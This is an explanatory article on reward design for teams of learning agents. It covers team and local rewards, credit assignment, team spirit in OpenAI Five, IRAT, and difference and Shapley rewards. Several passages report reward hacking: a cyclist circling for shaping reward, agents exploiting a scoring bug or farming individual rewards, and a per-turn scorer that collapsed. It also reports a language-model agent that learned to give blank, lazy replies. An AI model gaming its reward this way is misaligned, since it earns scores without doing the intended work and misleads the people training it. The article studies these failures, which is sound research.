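# Reward design for teamwork among learning agents: immediate feedback and mis-specified cooperative incentives

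## What does it mean to design a reward for a team of learning agents?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several agents that act in the same surroundings, such as robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or, more recently, language models that divide a task between them. Reward design means deciding what earns each agent a reward and when that reward arrives. Whether the agents learn to work together depends heavily on these two choices. A designer can reward every agent for the joint result or each one for its own, and can give the reward at the end of the task or along the way. These choices affect both how fast the team learns and what it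 learns.

### The learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard account for a single agent. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of picking each available action in each state. A learning algorithm uses the record of states, actions and rewards to adjust the policy. A complete run, such as one game of chess, is called an episode.

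The algorithm does not try to maximise the next reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the coming rewards and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. A reward of 1 that arrives 50 steps later adds about 0.61 to the return if γ is 0.99 but less than 0.006 if γ is 0.9, so an agent with the lower factor has almost no incentive to work for it.

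An exercise in the chapter shows how easily a sensible-looking reward can fail. A designer gives a robot +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. A quick escape and a slow one both give a return of exactly 1, so nothing in the reward favours speed. A discount factor below 1 would fix this, as would a penalty of 1 for every step spent inside. The chapter's general advice is to use the reward to specify "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved".

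### One reward function for each agent

The usual model for several agents is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. As Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) define it in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the game has a set of agents, a set of states and a set of actions for each agent. At each step all the agents act at once, and their choices together form the joint action. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. Each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which maps the state, the joint action and the next state to a number, so one agent's reward can depend on what all the others did. In many applications the agents see only part of the state, which a more general version of the model allows for.

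The reward functions determine what kind of game the agents play. If they are all the same, every agent receives the same reward at every step, and whatever raises one agent's return raises everyone's. This is a fully cooperative task, which Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) call a team Markov game in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward functions differ without being strictly opposed, the task is a mixed-motive one. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of cars at a busy junction, where all of them gain by avoiding collisions but each also gains by getting through quickly. In some mixed-motive tasks, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly even though all would do better if they all cooperated.

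The designer often decides whether a task is cooperative by choosing how to reward the agents. Albrecht and colleagues use a small test world called level-based foraging throughout their book. Robots on a grid collect items, some of which need two or more robots working together. If every robot gets +1 whenever anyone collects an item, the task is fully cooperative. If only the robots that took part in the collection are rewarded, the same grid with the same items becomes mixed-motive, because a robot can now gain by reaching an item before its teammates do. A company that owns all the robots in its warehouse can choose either version, but a company that owns one car in traffic cannot set the rewards of the other cars.

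There are two reasons to train separate agents rather than a single central program that controls the whole team. The first is that a central controller has to choose among many more actions. If each foraging robot has six actions, a central controller for three robots faces 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible joint actions at every step, while three separate agents face six each. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 11-by-11 grid with two robots and two items, averaging over 50 training runs. The separate agents learned the task faster, but the central learner eventually caught up, and both arrived at the same optimal plan of 13 steps. The second reason is that a search-and-rescue team may have no reliable link to a central controller, in which case each robot has to act on what it sees itself.

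### Three robots and three sites

In a simple example of a team reward, three robots, A, B and C, each choose one of three sites to cover. The first site is worth 10, the second 6 and the third 4. A site's value counts only once, even if several robots cover that site.

| | Site 1 (worth 10) | Site 2 (worth 6) | Site 3 (worth 4) | Team earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present positions | A and B | C | nobody | 16 |
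| If A moved to the third site | B | C | A | 20 |

The team earns the best possible score, 20, whenever the robots spread out, one to a site. Six of the 27 possible combinations of choices achieve this. Having several perfect combinations creates a mild difficulty, because the robots have to settle on the same one. In the present position, either A or B could usefully move, and nothing in the situation determines which one should.

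The example has only one round, so the agents' choices and the reward fall together. Most real tasks also have a time dimension.

### Who caused the result, and when

Suppose the designer gives all three robots the team's reward of 16. The number is correct, but it is hard to learn from. C contributed by covering the second site alone, while A and B duplicated each other's work. Because A and B receive the same reward as C, they have some reason to keep doing so. Working out which agent caused a reward is the problem of multi-agent credit assignment. Working out which earlier action caused it is temporal credit assignment, which is a problem even for a single agent. For example, a chess program that loses on move 60 may have gone wrong on move 20.

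In a longer task, the two questions arise together. Albrecht and colleagues describe a moment in level-based foraging when three robots all try to collect an item and all receive +1. Two of them stand next to the same item and lift it together, while the third tries to collect a different item that is too heavy for it and contributes nothing. The +1 still rewards the third robot's failed attempt and the moves that brought it to the wrong place. A human watching the grid can see this immediately, but a learning algorithm receives only positions, actions and a +1, and has to work out the rules about weights and distances before it can tell the contributions apart.

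A shared reward makes the problem worse and can produce a lazy agent, which learns to contribute little while the others do the work. But Albrecht and colleagues point out that giving the third robot no reward would not remove the problem. The two successful robots would still have to learn that they needed each other and did not need the third. Difference rewards, which compare the team's score with what it would have been without a given agent, are one attempt to include the missing information in the reward.

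### Teammates that keep changing

Both questions are harder because all the agents in a team are learning at once. A lone agent in a fixed environment can try an action many times and average the results. In a team, each agent's teammates are part of its environment, so the environment changes as they learn, and the agent ends up averaging results from conditions that no longer hold. Wong and colleagues call this the moving-target problem, in which the best policy for one agent changes as the policies of the others change.

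In the three-robot example, A's best choice can reverse only because B learns to act differently. C stays at the second site throughout. When B is at the third site, A does best to cover the first, which gives a team score of 20, while joining B at the third would give only 10. If B then learns to prefer the first site, A's old choice gives 16 and going to the third site gives 20.

The problem gets worse when agents adjust at the same time. In the table, A and B are both at the first site. Either one could raise the score to 20 by moving to the third, provided the other stays. If both move, the first site is empty and the team's score drops from 16 to 10. Both then move back for the same reason. Real learning algorithms shift probabilities gradually and try random actions, which can break this kind of tie, but cycles do occur in practice.

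When teammates are still learning, it is harder to tell which agent caused a result, because the same action earns different rewards depending on how the others behave at that stage of training. It is also harder to tell when the cause occurred. The value of an early move depends on what follows, including teammates' later moves, and by the time an agent has seen enough late rewards to credit the early move, its teammates may have stopped making the moves that made it valuable.

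Instability is always a risk in team training, but it does not guarantee failure, and how much it matters is partly an open question. Albrecht and colleagues report that every known proof that learning settles down covers only restricted kinds of game, and two of the results they describe apply only to games with two agents and two actions. Yet they also report that simple independent learners, which treat their teammates as part of the environment, often do about as well as the most sophisticated methods.

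### How language models learn from rewards

Language models go through the same loop in a slightly unusual form. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), the state is the text so far, and the reward often comes only once, when something scores the finished answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used way of turning that single score into a training signal. The model attempts the same question several times, and each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. If one rollout in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard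 deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek used 64 rollouts per question in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a model to reason at length. GRPO is attractive because it uses the group average as a baseline, while an earlier method needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to supply one.

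The comparison only works if the rollouts differ. When they all receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens most with questions that are far too easy or far too hard. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) looks for ways to make the rollouts more varied.

GRPO with a single final score also does almost nothing to solve temporal credit assignment. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a mistake in the middle of a correct solution as much as the step that corrected it. If two models had written the rollout together, the score would not be enough to tell which one was responsible for the result either.

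### Mis-specified rewards and reward hacking

All of this assumes that the reward is right and the only difficulty is learning from it. A reward is mis-specified if the behaviour that maximises it is not what the designer wanted. This can lead to reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which the agent scores highly on the reward while failing to do what the reward was meant to encourage. A mis-specified reward can go unnoticed for a long time if training never finds the behaviour that exploits it, but better learning algorithms are more likely to find it.

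In a well-known single-agent case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and added extra reward along the way to speed up learning. The agent learned to ride in circles, because circling collected the extra reward repeatedly and earned more than reaching the goal would have.

Developers of language models have the same worry. DeepSeek's engineers scored mathematics and code by fixed rules, such as whether the final answer matches or the program passes its tests, because they had found that learned neural scorers were open to reward hacking in large-scale training. For general requests, where no such rule exists, they used a learned scorer of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because using it for longer might lead to hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* is the developer's own account, so it is better evidence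 that practitioners worry about reward hacking than of how often it occurs. Fixed rules do not fully prevent the problem either, because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

There are more ways to get a team's reward wrong, because the designer has to score a combination of behaviours. Suppose the scoring software has a small bug and counts a site once for every robot on it. Spreading out still earns 20, but crowding all three robots onto the first site now earns 30 and leaves the other two uncovered.

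## Should each agent be rewarded for its own result or for the team's?

The main alternative to a team reward is a local reward, which scores each agent on its own measured result. In the three-robot example, the obvious local reward is the value of the site a robot covers. If A leaves the first site, which it shares with B, for the empty third one, its reward falls from 10 to 4. A therefore stays, although moving would raise the team's score from 16 to 20. C also has a reason to leave the second site, worth 6, for the first, so all three robots end up at the first site and the team's score falls to 10.

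A more careful designer might split each site's value equally among the robots that cover it. C then stays where it is, since 6 is more than a third of 10. But A still gets more from half of the first site (5) than from all of the third (4). No robot can increase its own reward by moving, so the team's total stays at 16.

### The price of a shared score

The team reward encourages A to act in the team's interest, but it is harder to learn from because A's score also depends on where B and C went. With a simple local reward, A gets 10 every time it goes to the first site, whatever the others do.

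This problem grows with the size of the team. Suppose the team's score is the sum of N contributions, one from each agent, which vary independently between episodes and have the same variance, σ². Because the contributions are independent, their variances add up, so the team's score has a variance of Nσ² and each agent's contribution accounts for 1/N of it. An agent's own behaviour therefore accounts for a third of the variation in its reward in a team of three, and 1% in a team of 100.

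Rewarding each agent for the team's score makes learning slower because teammates' contributions add noise. Suppose an agent is comparing two actions, one of which adds one more point to the team's score, and each teammate's contribution has a variance of 1. The agent tries each action m times and compares the averages. In a team of N agents, the noise from teammates gives this comparison a standard error of √(2(N − 1)/m). To reduce the error to a quarter of a point, the agent needs 32 tries of each action if it has one teammate and 1,568 if it has 49. Dividing the team's score by N makes no difference, because it shrinks the agent's own effect and the noise by the same factor.

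The 1/N figure is only a rule of thumb, because teammates do not contribute independently or equally, and they add less noise once their policies settle. Difference rewards can also remove some of the noise.

### Why team members become idle

Sharing the proceeds of teamwork can make people idle. In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed teams whose members share what the team produces but each bear the cost of their own effort. Suppose five people split their output equally, and each person's effort costs them 1 and adds 3 to the output. A worker gets back only 3/5 = 0.6 from their own effort, less than the 1 it costs. If all five work, each ends up with 15/5 − 1 = 2. If one stops, that person gets 12/5 = 2.4 and the other four get 1.4 each. Everyone has the same reason to stop, and if they all do, they all get nothing.

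Unequal shares do not solve the problem. Holmström proved that if only the joint output is visible and the members divide all of it among themselves, no sharing rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. One solution is to let an outsider keep some of the output when it falls short of the target, so that the members together lose more than the shortfall.

Designers of learning agents can avoid this problem more easily because a reward is a number in a computer program. They can give all five agents the full 3 without having to find a total of 15. Each agent then gains 3 for an effort that costs it 1, so it is better off working. Dividing the reward is also harmless if the agents have no private costs, or if the designer divides the costs in the same way, because this only multiplies every reward by the same number. Holmström's problem arises when an agent bears all of a cost,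 such as a penalty for using energy, but receives only a fraction of the gain.

Agents that receive the full team reward, with no penalty for effort, can still become lazy. Sunehag and colleagues described how this happens in their 2017 paper on value decomposition, a method that learns to split a team's expected return into a part for each agent. One agent learns a useful policy first, while the second is still exploring (trying actions more or less at random) and gets in its way. Suppose the team earns 10 when the second agent stands still and 8 when it explores, although two skilled agents would earn 15. The second agent has only seen that standing still brings more reward than exploring, so it learns to stand still. It would do better in the long run under the same reward if it kept practising.

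The two kinds of idleness need different remedies. Rewarding each agent for the full value of its effort fixes a bad incentive, but the second agent in this example already has a good one. It needs a reward that reflects improvements in its own skills, or some protection for its early attempts.

### Adding the two rewards together

A local reward is easy to learn from and a team reward has the right goal, so an obvious compromise is to add them. The result depends on their relative weights. If the designer adds the full value of A's site to the team's score, A gets 10 + 16 = 26 for staying and 4 + 20 = 24 for moving, so it still stays. If the designer first multiplies the local reward by a weight w, A does better by moving only when w is below two-thirds.

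Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, tested several such mixtures on simulated computer networks. Each agent is a router that decides how to split its incoming traffic between the available paths. The goal is to minimize the load on the network's busiest link, which leaves room for sudden bursts of traffic. The global reward is 1 minus that load, measured as a fraction of the link's capacity.

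They tried two kinds of local reward. The "direct" version depends only on the links attached to the router, while the "basin" version depends on all the links that the router's traffic can reach. They also added each one to the global reward, with a weight that either stayed fixed or fell during training. The table shows the percentage of training runs that converged, with ten runs for each combination of reward and network.

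| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Direct local | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Basin local | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Global + direct | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Global + basin | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Global + direct, falling weight | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Global + basin, falling weight | 90 | 90 | 50 |

The global reward did worst on all three networks, and every mixed reward matched or beat both of the rewards it combined. In most of the failed runs with the direct local reward, the most or least loaded link was one of two links just beyond the nearest learning router. No agent's direct reward covered those links, so no agent had an incentive to balance them.

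These results are suggestive, but Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. With ten runs each, a single run accounts for a gap of ten percentage points. Converging more often also did not always mean finding a better solution. On the complex network, the busiest link carried 80% of its capacity under the global reward and 65% under the basin mixture with a falling weight. But on the moderate network, the plain basin reward gave the best figure, 62%, while the falling-weight mixture reached 72.5%, hardly better than the global reward's 73.3%.

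The falling weight is attractive in theory because the agents finish by training on the designer's real goal. But the algorithm learns partly from stored past experience, and as the weight changes, the stored rewards no longer match the current ones. The results were sensitive to how much experience was stored and how fast the weight fell, so Mao and colleagues recommend the fixed mixture.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

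OpenAI used a similar idea on a much larger scale for OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight to destroy each other's base. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains, the designers gave the heroes many small rewards and penalties in addition to a reward for winning. Some went to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained and −1 for dying, while others, such as the rewards for destroying enemy buildings, went to the whole team. A number called team spirit, written τ (tau), then set how far the heroes shared what they had earned. If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the reward that hero i learns from is

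rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing. At τ = 0, the hero that earned the reward keeps all 10. At τ = 0.5, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 and each of the others gets 1. At τ = 1, each hero gets 2. The total is always 10, so team spirit changes only how the reward is divided. It spreads penalties the same way, which avoids Holmström's problem of private costs and shared benefits.

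The designers wanted the heroes to end up playing for the team, which means τ = 1. But they found that a lower τ early in training made the learning signal less noisy, giving each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting skills. The schedule therefore moves from individual rewards towards fully shared ones. This fits the 1/N argument, since a beginner's reward should depend mostly on its own actions until it can contribute to the team.

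OpenAI reports that the system reached superhuman performance, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of team spirit, because the system also relied on an enormous amount of training and many other design choices.

Team spirit makes agents care about the average of the individual rewards, which helps only if that average rises and falls with what the designer wants. In the three-robot example, if robots at the same site split its value, A earns 5 by staying and 4 by moving, while the average reward is 5.33 if A stays and 6.67 if it moves. A therefore does better to move once τ is above 3/7, or about 0.43. But if every robot gets the full value of its site, the average counts the first site twice when A stays. The average is then 8.67 if A stays and 6.67 if it moves, so A prefers to stay even at τ = 1.

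### Learning two policies at once

A weighted sum of individual and team rewards makes a single policy serve two goals that may conflict. To separate these goals, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed IRAT in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent learns an individual policy from its frequent individual rewards and a team policy from the rare team reward. During training, only the individual policy acts, and both policies learn from the experience it gathers. Early on, a penalty pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so that the team policy picks up basic skills. As that penalty fades, a second one grows and pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, which steers exploration towards what helps the team. After training, each agent uses only its team policy.

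Wang and colleagues tested IRAT on small simulated tasks that varied in how trustworthy the individual rewards were. In the most favourable task, five slow predators chase two faster prey. Each predator gets a reward for touching the prey and a penalty that grows with its distance from the nearest prey, but the team scores only when at least two predators touch the same prey. Agents trained on the team reward alone hardly learned anything, because they almost never scored by chance. Agents trained on individual rewards alone did fairly well, and those trained on the sum of the two rewards did worse than that. IRAT did best.

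In another task, the individual reward was misleading. Four agents had to find two landmarks, and discovering each one took at least two agents. Each agent's penalty depended on its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark, so when a pair discovered the first landmark, the other became the nearest and the penalty jumped. The agents learned to hover instead of completing the task. Agents trained with the other methods found one landmark at best, while IRAT's agents overcame this problem and scored higher for the team, though their individual rewards fell.

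In a third task, the individual rewards conflicted directly with the team's goal. Three agents had to reach a target at the same moment, but the target was smaller than they were, so they could not succeed without colliding, and the individual rewards penalised collisions. IRAT again earned far more team reward than the alternatives. Collision penalties are common and reasonable, so a designer can easily build in a conflict like this by accident.

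A more realistic test used a five-a-side football simulation in which the team reward was 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. The individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and keeping the ball. IRAT averaged six goals a game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million to reach that average. Agents trained only on individual rewards scored well at first, but they scored less after about 15 million steps, as they found ways to collect those rewards that did not lead to goals. Adding the two rewards together gave a fast start but a lower final score.

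The plain team reward matched IRAT only near the end of the 50 million steps, so in this task the individual rewards sped up learning but did not raise the final level of play. Faster learning is valuable when training is expensive, but it does not show that teams need individual rewards to play well. The individual rewards also did not always shape behaviour as intended. Despite the rewards for passing, every method learned to dribble into the box and shoot, which was enough to beat the simple scripted opponents.

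### Sharing within smaller groups

A designer can choose which agents share rewards with each other, instead of how much each agent shares. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided a population of agents into several teams that were not competing. Each agent received only the average reward of its own team.

They first worked out when such teams make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents meet, and each can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If the other agent is a stranger, cooperating simply costs c. If it is a teammate, the pair as a whole gains b − c, and the model credits each of them with half of that. Suppose an agent has to choose before it knows whom it will meet, and ν (nu) is the probability of meeting a teammate. Cooperation pays when the expected gain with teammates covers the expected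 loss with strangers:

ν(b − c)/2 ≥ (1 − ν)c

which simplifies to

ν ≥ 2c/(b + c)

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 2/6, or one-third. At that point, an agent has a one-third chance of gaining 2 and a two-thirds chance of losing 1, so it breaks even. The chance of meeting a teammate has to be at least two-thirds if the benefit falls to 2, but only about 18% if it rises to 10.

Radke and colleagues then trained 30 agents on repeated rounds of the game. When they divided the agents into five teams of six, each agent had a one-in-five chance of meeting a teammate, which is below the threshold for both b = 2 and b = 5. The agents could see which team their partner belonged to, and they quickly learned to cooperate with teammates in both cases. With b = 2 they defected against everyone else, as the formula suggests, but with b = 5 they also learned to cooperate with agents on other teams.

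The same thing happened with other team sizes. When b was 5 or 10, every division into teams of two or more earned about as much as a single team of 30, although the formula favoured defection in seven of these 12 cases. The formula therefore describes the incentives in a single round but is a poor guide to what these agents learn. It is unclear why the agents behave generously. Their generosity may be a stable convention between the teams, or it may be a side effect of noisy rewards, since an agent that sees only its team's average may have trouble noticing that defecting against other teams would earn more.

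The researchers got a more surprising result in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Eating an apple earns 1 and cleaning earns nothing, so each agent earns more by leaving the cleaning to others. Six agents split into two teams of three, or three teams of two, earned more than six agents acting alone. They also out-earned a single team of six, even though that team had no conflicts of interest.

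In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) proposed that increasing the size of a team that shares rewards has two opposing effects. The first is that sharing helps an agent learn to do work that produces rewards elsewhere. Suppose an agent has to visit one place to switch on a reward that can only be collected in another. On its own, it gets nothing for the visit and may never learn to make it. In a team of n, it gets a share, r/n, if a teammate happens to be collecting a reward of r at that moment, which is more likely in a larger team. The second effect is that the average reward varies less as the team grows, and Radke and colleagues prove that the information it carries about what the team did falls towards zero. Beyond some team size, this loss of information outweighs the benefit of sharing.

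Their experiments fit this account. In a small test world built around the switch, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%, but that share kept falling as teams grew beyond two. In Cleanup, the best results came from teams of two and four, which split evenly into cleaners and pickers. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river and added little. In a larger foraging game where agents need both food and water, a lone agent earned nothing, and teams of two to four did better than larger ones.

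These experiments put only one team in each world, so a larger team also meant more agents competing for the same apples. Some of the decline may therefore come from crowding rather than credit assignment. The earlier Cleanup experiment avoids this problem because it compared different ways of dividing the same six agents. Together, the two papers are good evidence that sharing rewards with a few teammates can work better than sharing them with everyone. The figure of two to four comes from small games with few roles, and there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere.

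### A lazy partner in a team of language models

Teams of language models can become lazy as well. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, an earlier system in which two agents take turns to solve mathematics problems. The meta-thinking agent plans the solution and checks progress, and the reasoning agent does the detailed work. Both are the same language model with different instructions. Training uses a version of GRPO for conversations that gives every turn the same advantage, whichever agent wrote it.

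In one of their examples, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent, which was supposed to plan, did the whole calculation itself. It noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank, then repeated 2,520 when it had to give an answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, and the reasoning agent might have caught the mistake if it had done its share of the work.

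To measure laziness more systematically, Zhang and colleagues tested how much each turn affected the next one. They blocked the model's attention to everything written in one turn, so that it continued as if that turn were missing, and compared the probabilities it gave to its next words with and without the block. If the probabilities hardly changed, the turn had contributed little. This test measures influence rather than quality, so a confusing remark can score higher than a useful check, but it does detect blank replies and mere repetition.

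By this measure, both agents contributed substantially before training. After ReMA's training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than its partner, and over a longer run its influence fell almost to zero. The researchers also compared accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 |
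| After ReMA's training | 74.4 |
| ReMA with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Dr. MAMR, the researchers' own method | 78.4 |

The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The loss of influence is much better evidence that something had gone wrong. The lack of any improvement from training is also striking. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the reasoning agent's influence, but not to its original level.

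Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides each conversation's contribution to the update by its number of turns so that long conversations don't dominate. If two conversations start the same way and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one. Training then reinforces the short one more strongly, unless something else offsets this threefold difference. A reasoning agent that replies with a blank or a summary tends to produce short conversations, so training reinforces its laziness along with the right answer.

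Under the formula, dividing by the number of turns favours short conversations only when they succeed. When both answers are wrong, the shorter conversation's negative advantage gets a larger weight, so training pushes the model away from it more strongly. The paper claims the opposite, that training penalises short conversations less in this case. Zhang and colleagues found that lazy conversations had fewer turns than others during the first 20 training steps, which fits their explanation but does not show that the division by turns caused the laziness.

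Their method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It removes the division by the number of turns. It adds credit for turns that influence the next one, averaged over similar turns in other attempts so that the estimate depends less on exact wording. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward when this makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% with Dr. MAMR. It scored 52.0% with ReMA, the original two-agent system, which was lower than the 55.1% for a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO.

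The researchers then removed each change in turn and retrained the model, testing it on four of the benchmarks.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| With the division by turns put back | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without credit for influence | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |
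| Single agent with GRPO | 16.7 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 48.6 |

Either restoring the division or removing the credit for influence eliminated the advantage over a single agent on all four tests. Restarts mattered less. Some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is two problems. The ablations measure accuracy, not influence, so they show that each change helped the team solve problems but not how much each one reduced the laziness.

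A second agent did not help on every benchmark, either. With a 14-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 62.5% against the single agent's 58.1%, but the single agent scored slightly higher on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A plain shared score has been enough for some other teams of language models, so ReMA's failure does not show that team rewards fail in general.

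Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, having a separate model score every turn. Training collapsed after only 30 steps, and they blame reward hacking.

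## How can an agent be rewarded for what it added to the team?

A difference reward is meant to combine the team reward's goal with the clearer feedback of a local reward, by paying each agent for the change it made to the team's score. If G is that score, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents, with i removed or replaced by a default)

The second term is a counterfactual, meaning the score in a situation that did not happen. If removing an agent makes no sense, the designer can replace its action with a default, such as standing still.

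In the three-robot example, A and B are at the first site, C is at the second, and the team earns 16. Without A, B would still cover the first site and the team would still earn 16, so A's difference reward is 0. B's is 0 for the same reason. Without C, the team would earn 10, so C gets 6. If A moves to the empty third site, the team earns 20. Without A it would earn 16, so A's reward rises from 0 to 4, and the team's total also rises by 4. Under the earlier local rewards, including the equal split of each site's value, A did better by staying.

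### Alignment and sensitivity

A's reward and the team's total rise by the same amount for a general reason. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while its teammates carry on as before. The subtracted term does not depend on i's action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(b) − Dᵢ(a) = G(b) − G(a)

An agent therefore gains from a switch exactly when the team does. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed difference rewards in the late 1990s, called this property "factoredness". A plain team reward has the same property, so factoredness alone is no reason to prefer a difference reward.

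Wolpert and Tumer's other requirement was sensitivity, which they called "learnability". An agent's reward should depend mainly on its own action, with little noise from its teammates. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that team rewards usually have poor learnability, especially in large groups. If the agents' contributions simply add up, the teammates' contributions appear in both terms of the difference reward and cancel. This removes the noise that slowed learning in the earlier 50-agent example.

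The subtraction rarely cancels all of the teammates' influence on an agent's reward. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is generally impossible to give every agent a reward that is both aligned and entirely free of that influence. In the three-robot example, A's difference reward for staying at the first site is 0 if B is there and 10 if B is not.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* named one version of the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed", as in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* illustrated this utility's advantage over the team's score with the bar problem, in which each agent picks a night to visit a bar that is pleasant when moderately full but unpleasant when crowded.

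As an invented example, suppose a night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which peaks at six visitors. A night with 12 visitors is worth 1.624 and one with 11 is worth 1.759, so each visitor on the 12-person night gets a difference reward of −0.135. An agent that switches to a night with one other visitor raises that night's value from 0.846 to 1.433 and gets +0.587. It can learn this without working out what happened on the other nights, because their values cancel out in the subtraction.

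The two-line proof covers a single decision. In longer tasks, a useful action may not affect the score immediately. A step towards a wildfire doesn't put out any of the fire, but *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) points out that the learning algorithm still credits it, because the return includes rewards from later steps. A more serious difficulty is that an agent's early actions can change the situation in which later comparisons are made. The subtracted term then depends on what the agent did, so the proof no longer applies. Potential-based difference rewards are one response to this problem.

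### Credit for the redundant robots

Whether A gains by moving depends on whether B moves as well. The table shows A's difference reward, with the team's score in brackets.

| | B stays at the first site | B moves to the third site |
|---|---|---|
| A stays at the first site | 0 (16) | 10 (20) |
| A moves to the third site | 4 (20) | 0 (10) |

If both move at once, both still get 0, because they are now redundant at the third site instead of the first. Moving is better for A only if the chance that B moves is below 2/7 (about 29%). The team reward has the same threshold, since the gaps within each column are the same. Difference rewards make an agent's own effect easier to see, but they do not determine which of two interchangeable robots should go.

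A reward of 0 is also a poor measure of what A and B are worth together. If a designer removed both robots because neither had earned anything, the team would lose 10.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, deals with this problem. It treats the team as if its members had joined one at a time, and credits each agent with what it added on joining, averaged over every possible order. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 10, and the other adds nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 5. C always adds 6, so it gets 6. These values add up to the team's 16, whereas the difference rewards add up to only 6.

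*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) recommends Shapley values for teams of language models because they divide the score fairly. Interchangeable agents get equal credit, an agent that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the credits always add up to the total. But a fair division can still create a bad incentive. If A moves to the third site, no two robots overlap, and each one's Shapley value is the value of its own site. A's credit therefore falls from 5 to 4, although the team gains 4. The Shapley value here gives the same credits as splitting each site's value equally, so A still has an incentive to stay put.

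### Predicting what would have happened

With three robots and a known scoring rule, anyone can work out the score without A. In most tasks, the only direct way is to run the task again, once for each agent and each decision. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces these extra runs with a prediction. During training, a neural network called a critic learns to predict the team's return from the current situation and everyone's actions. An agent's credit is the predicted return for the action it took, minus the average prediction over all its possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one:

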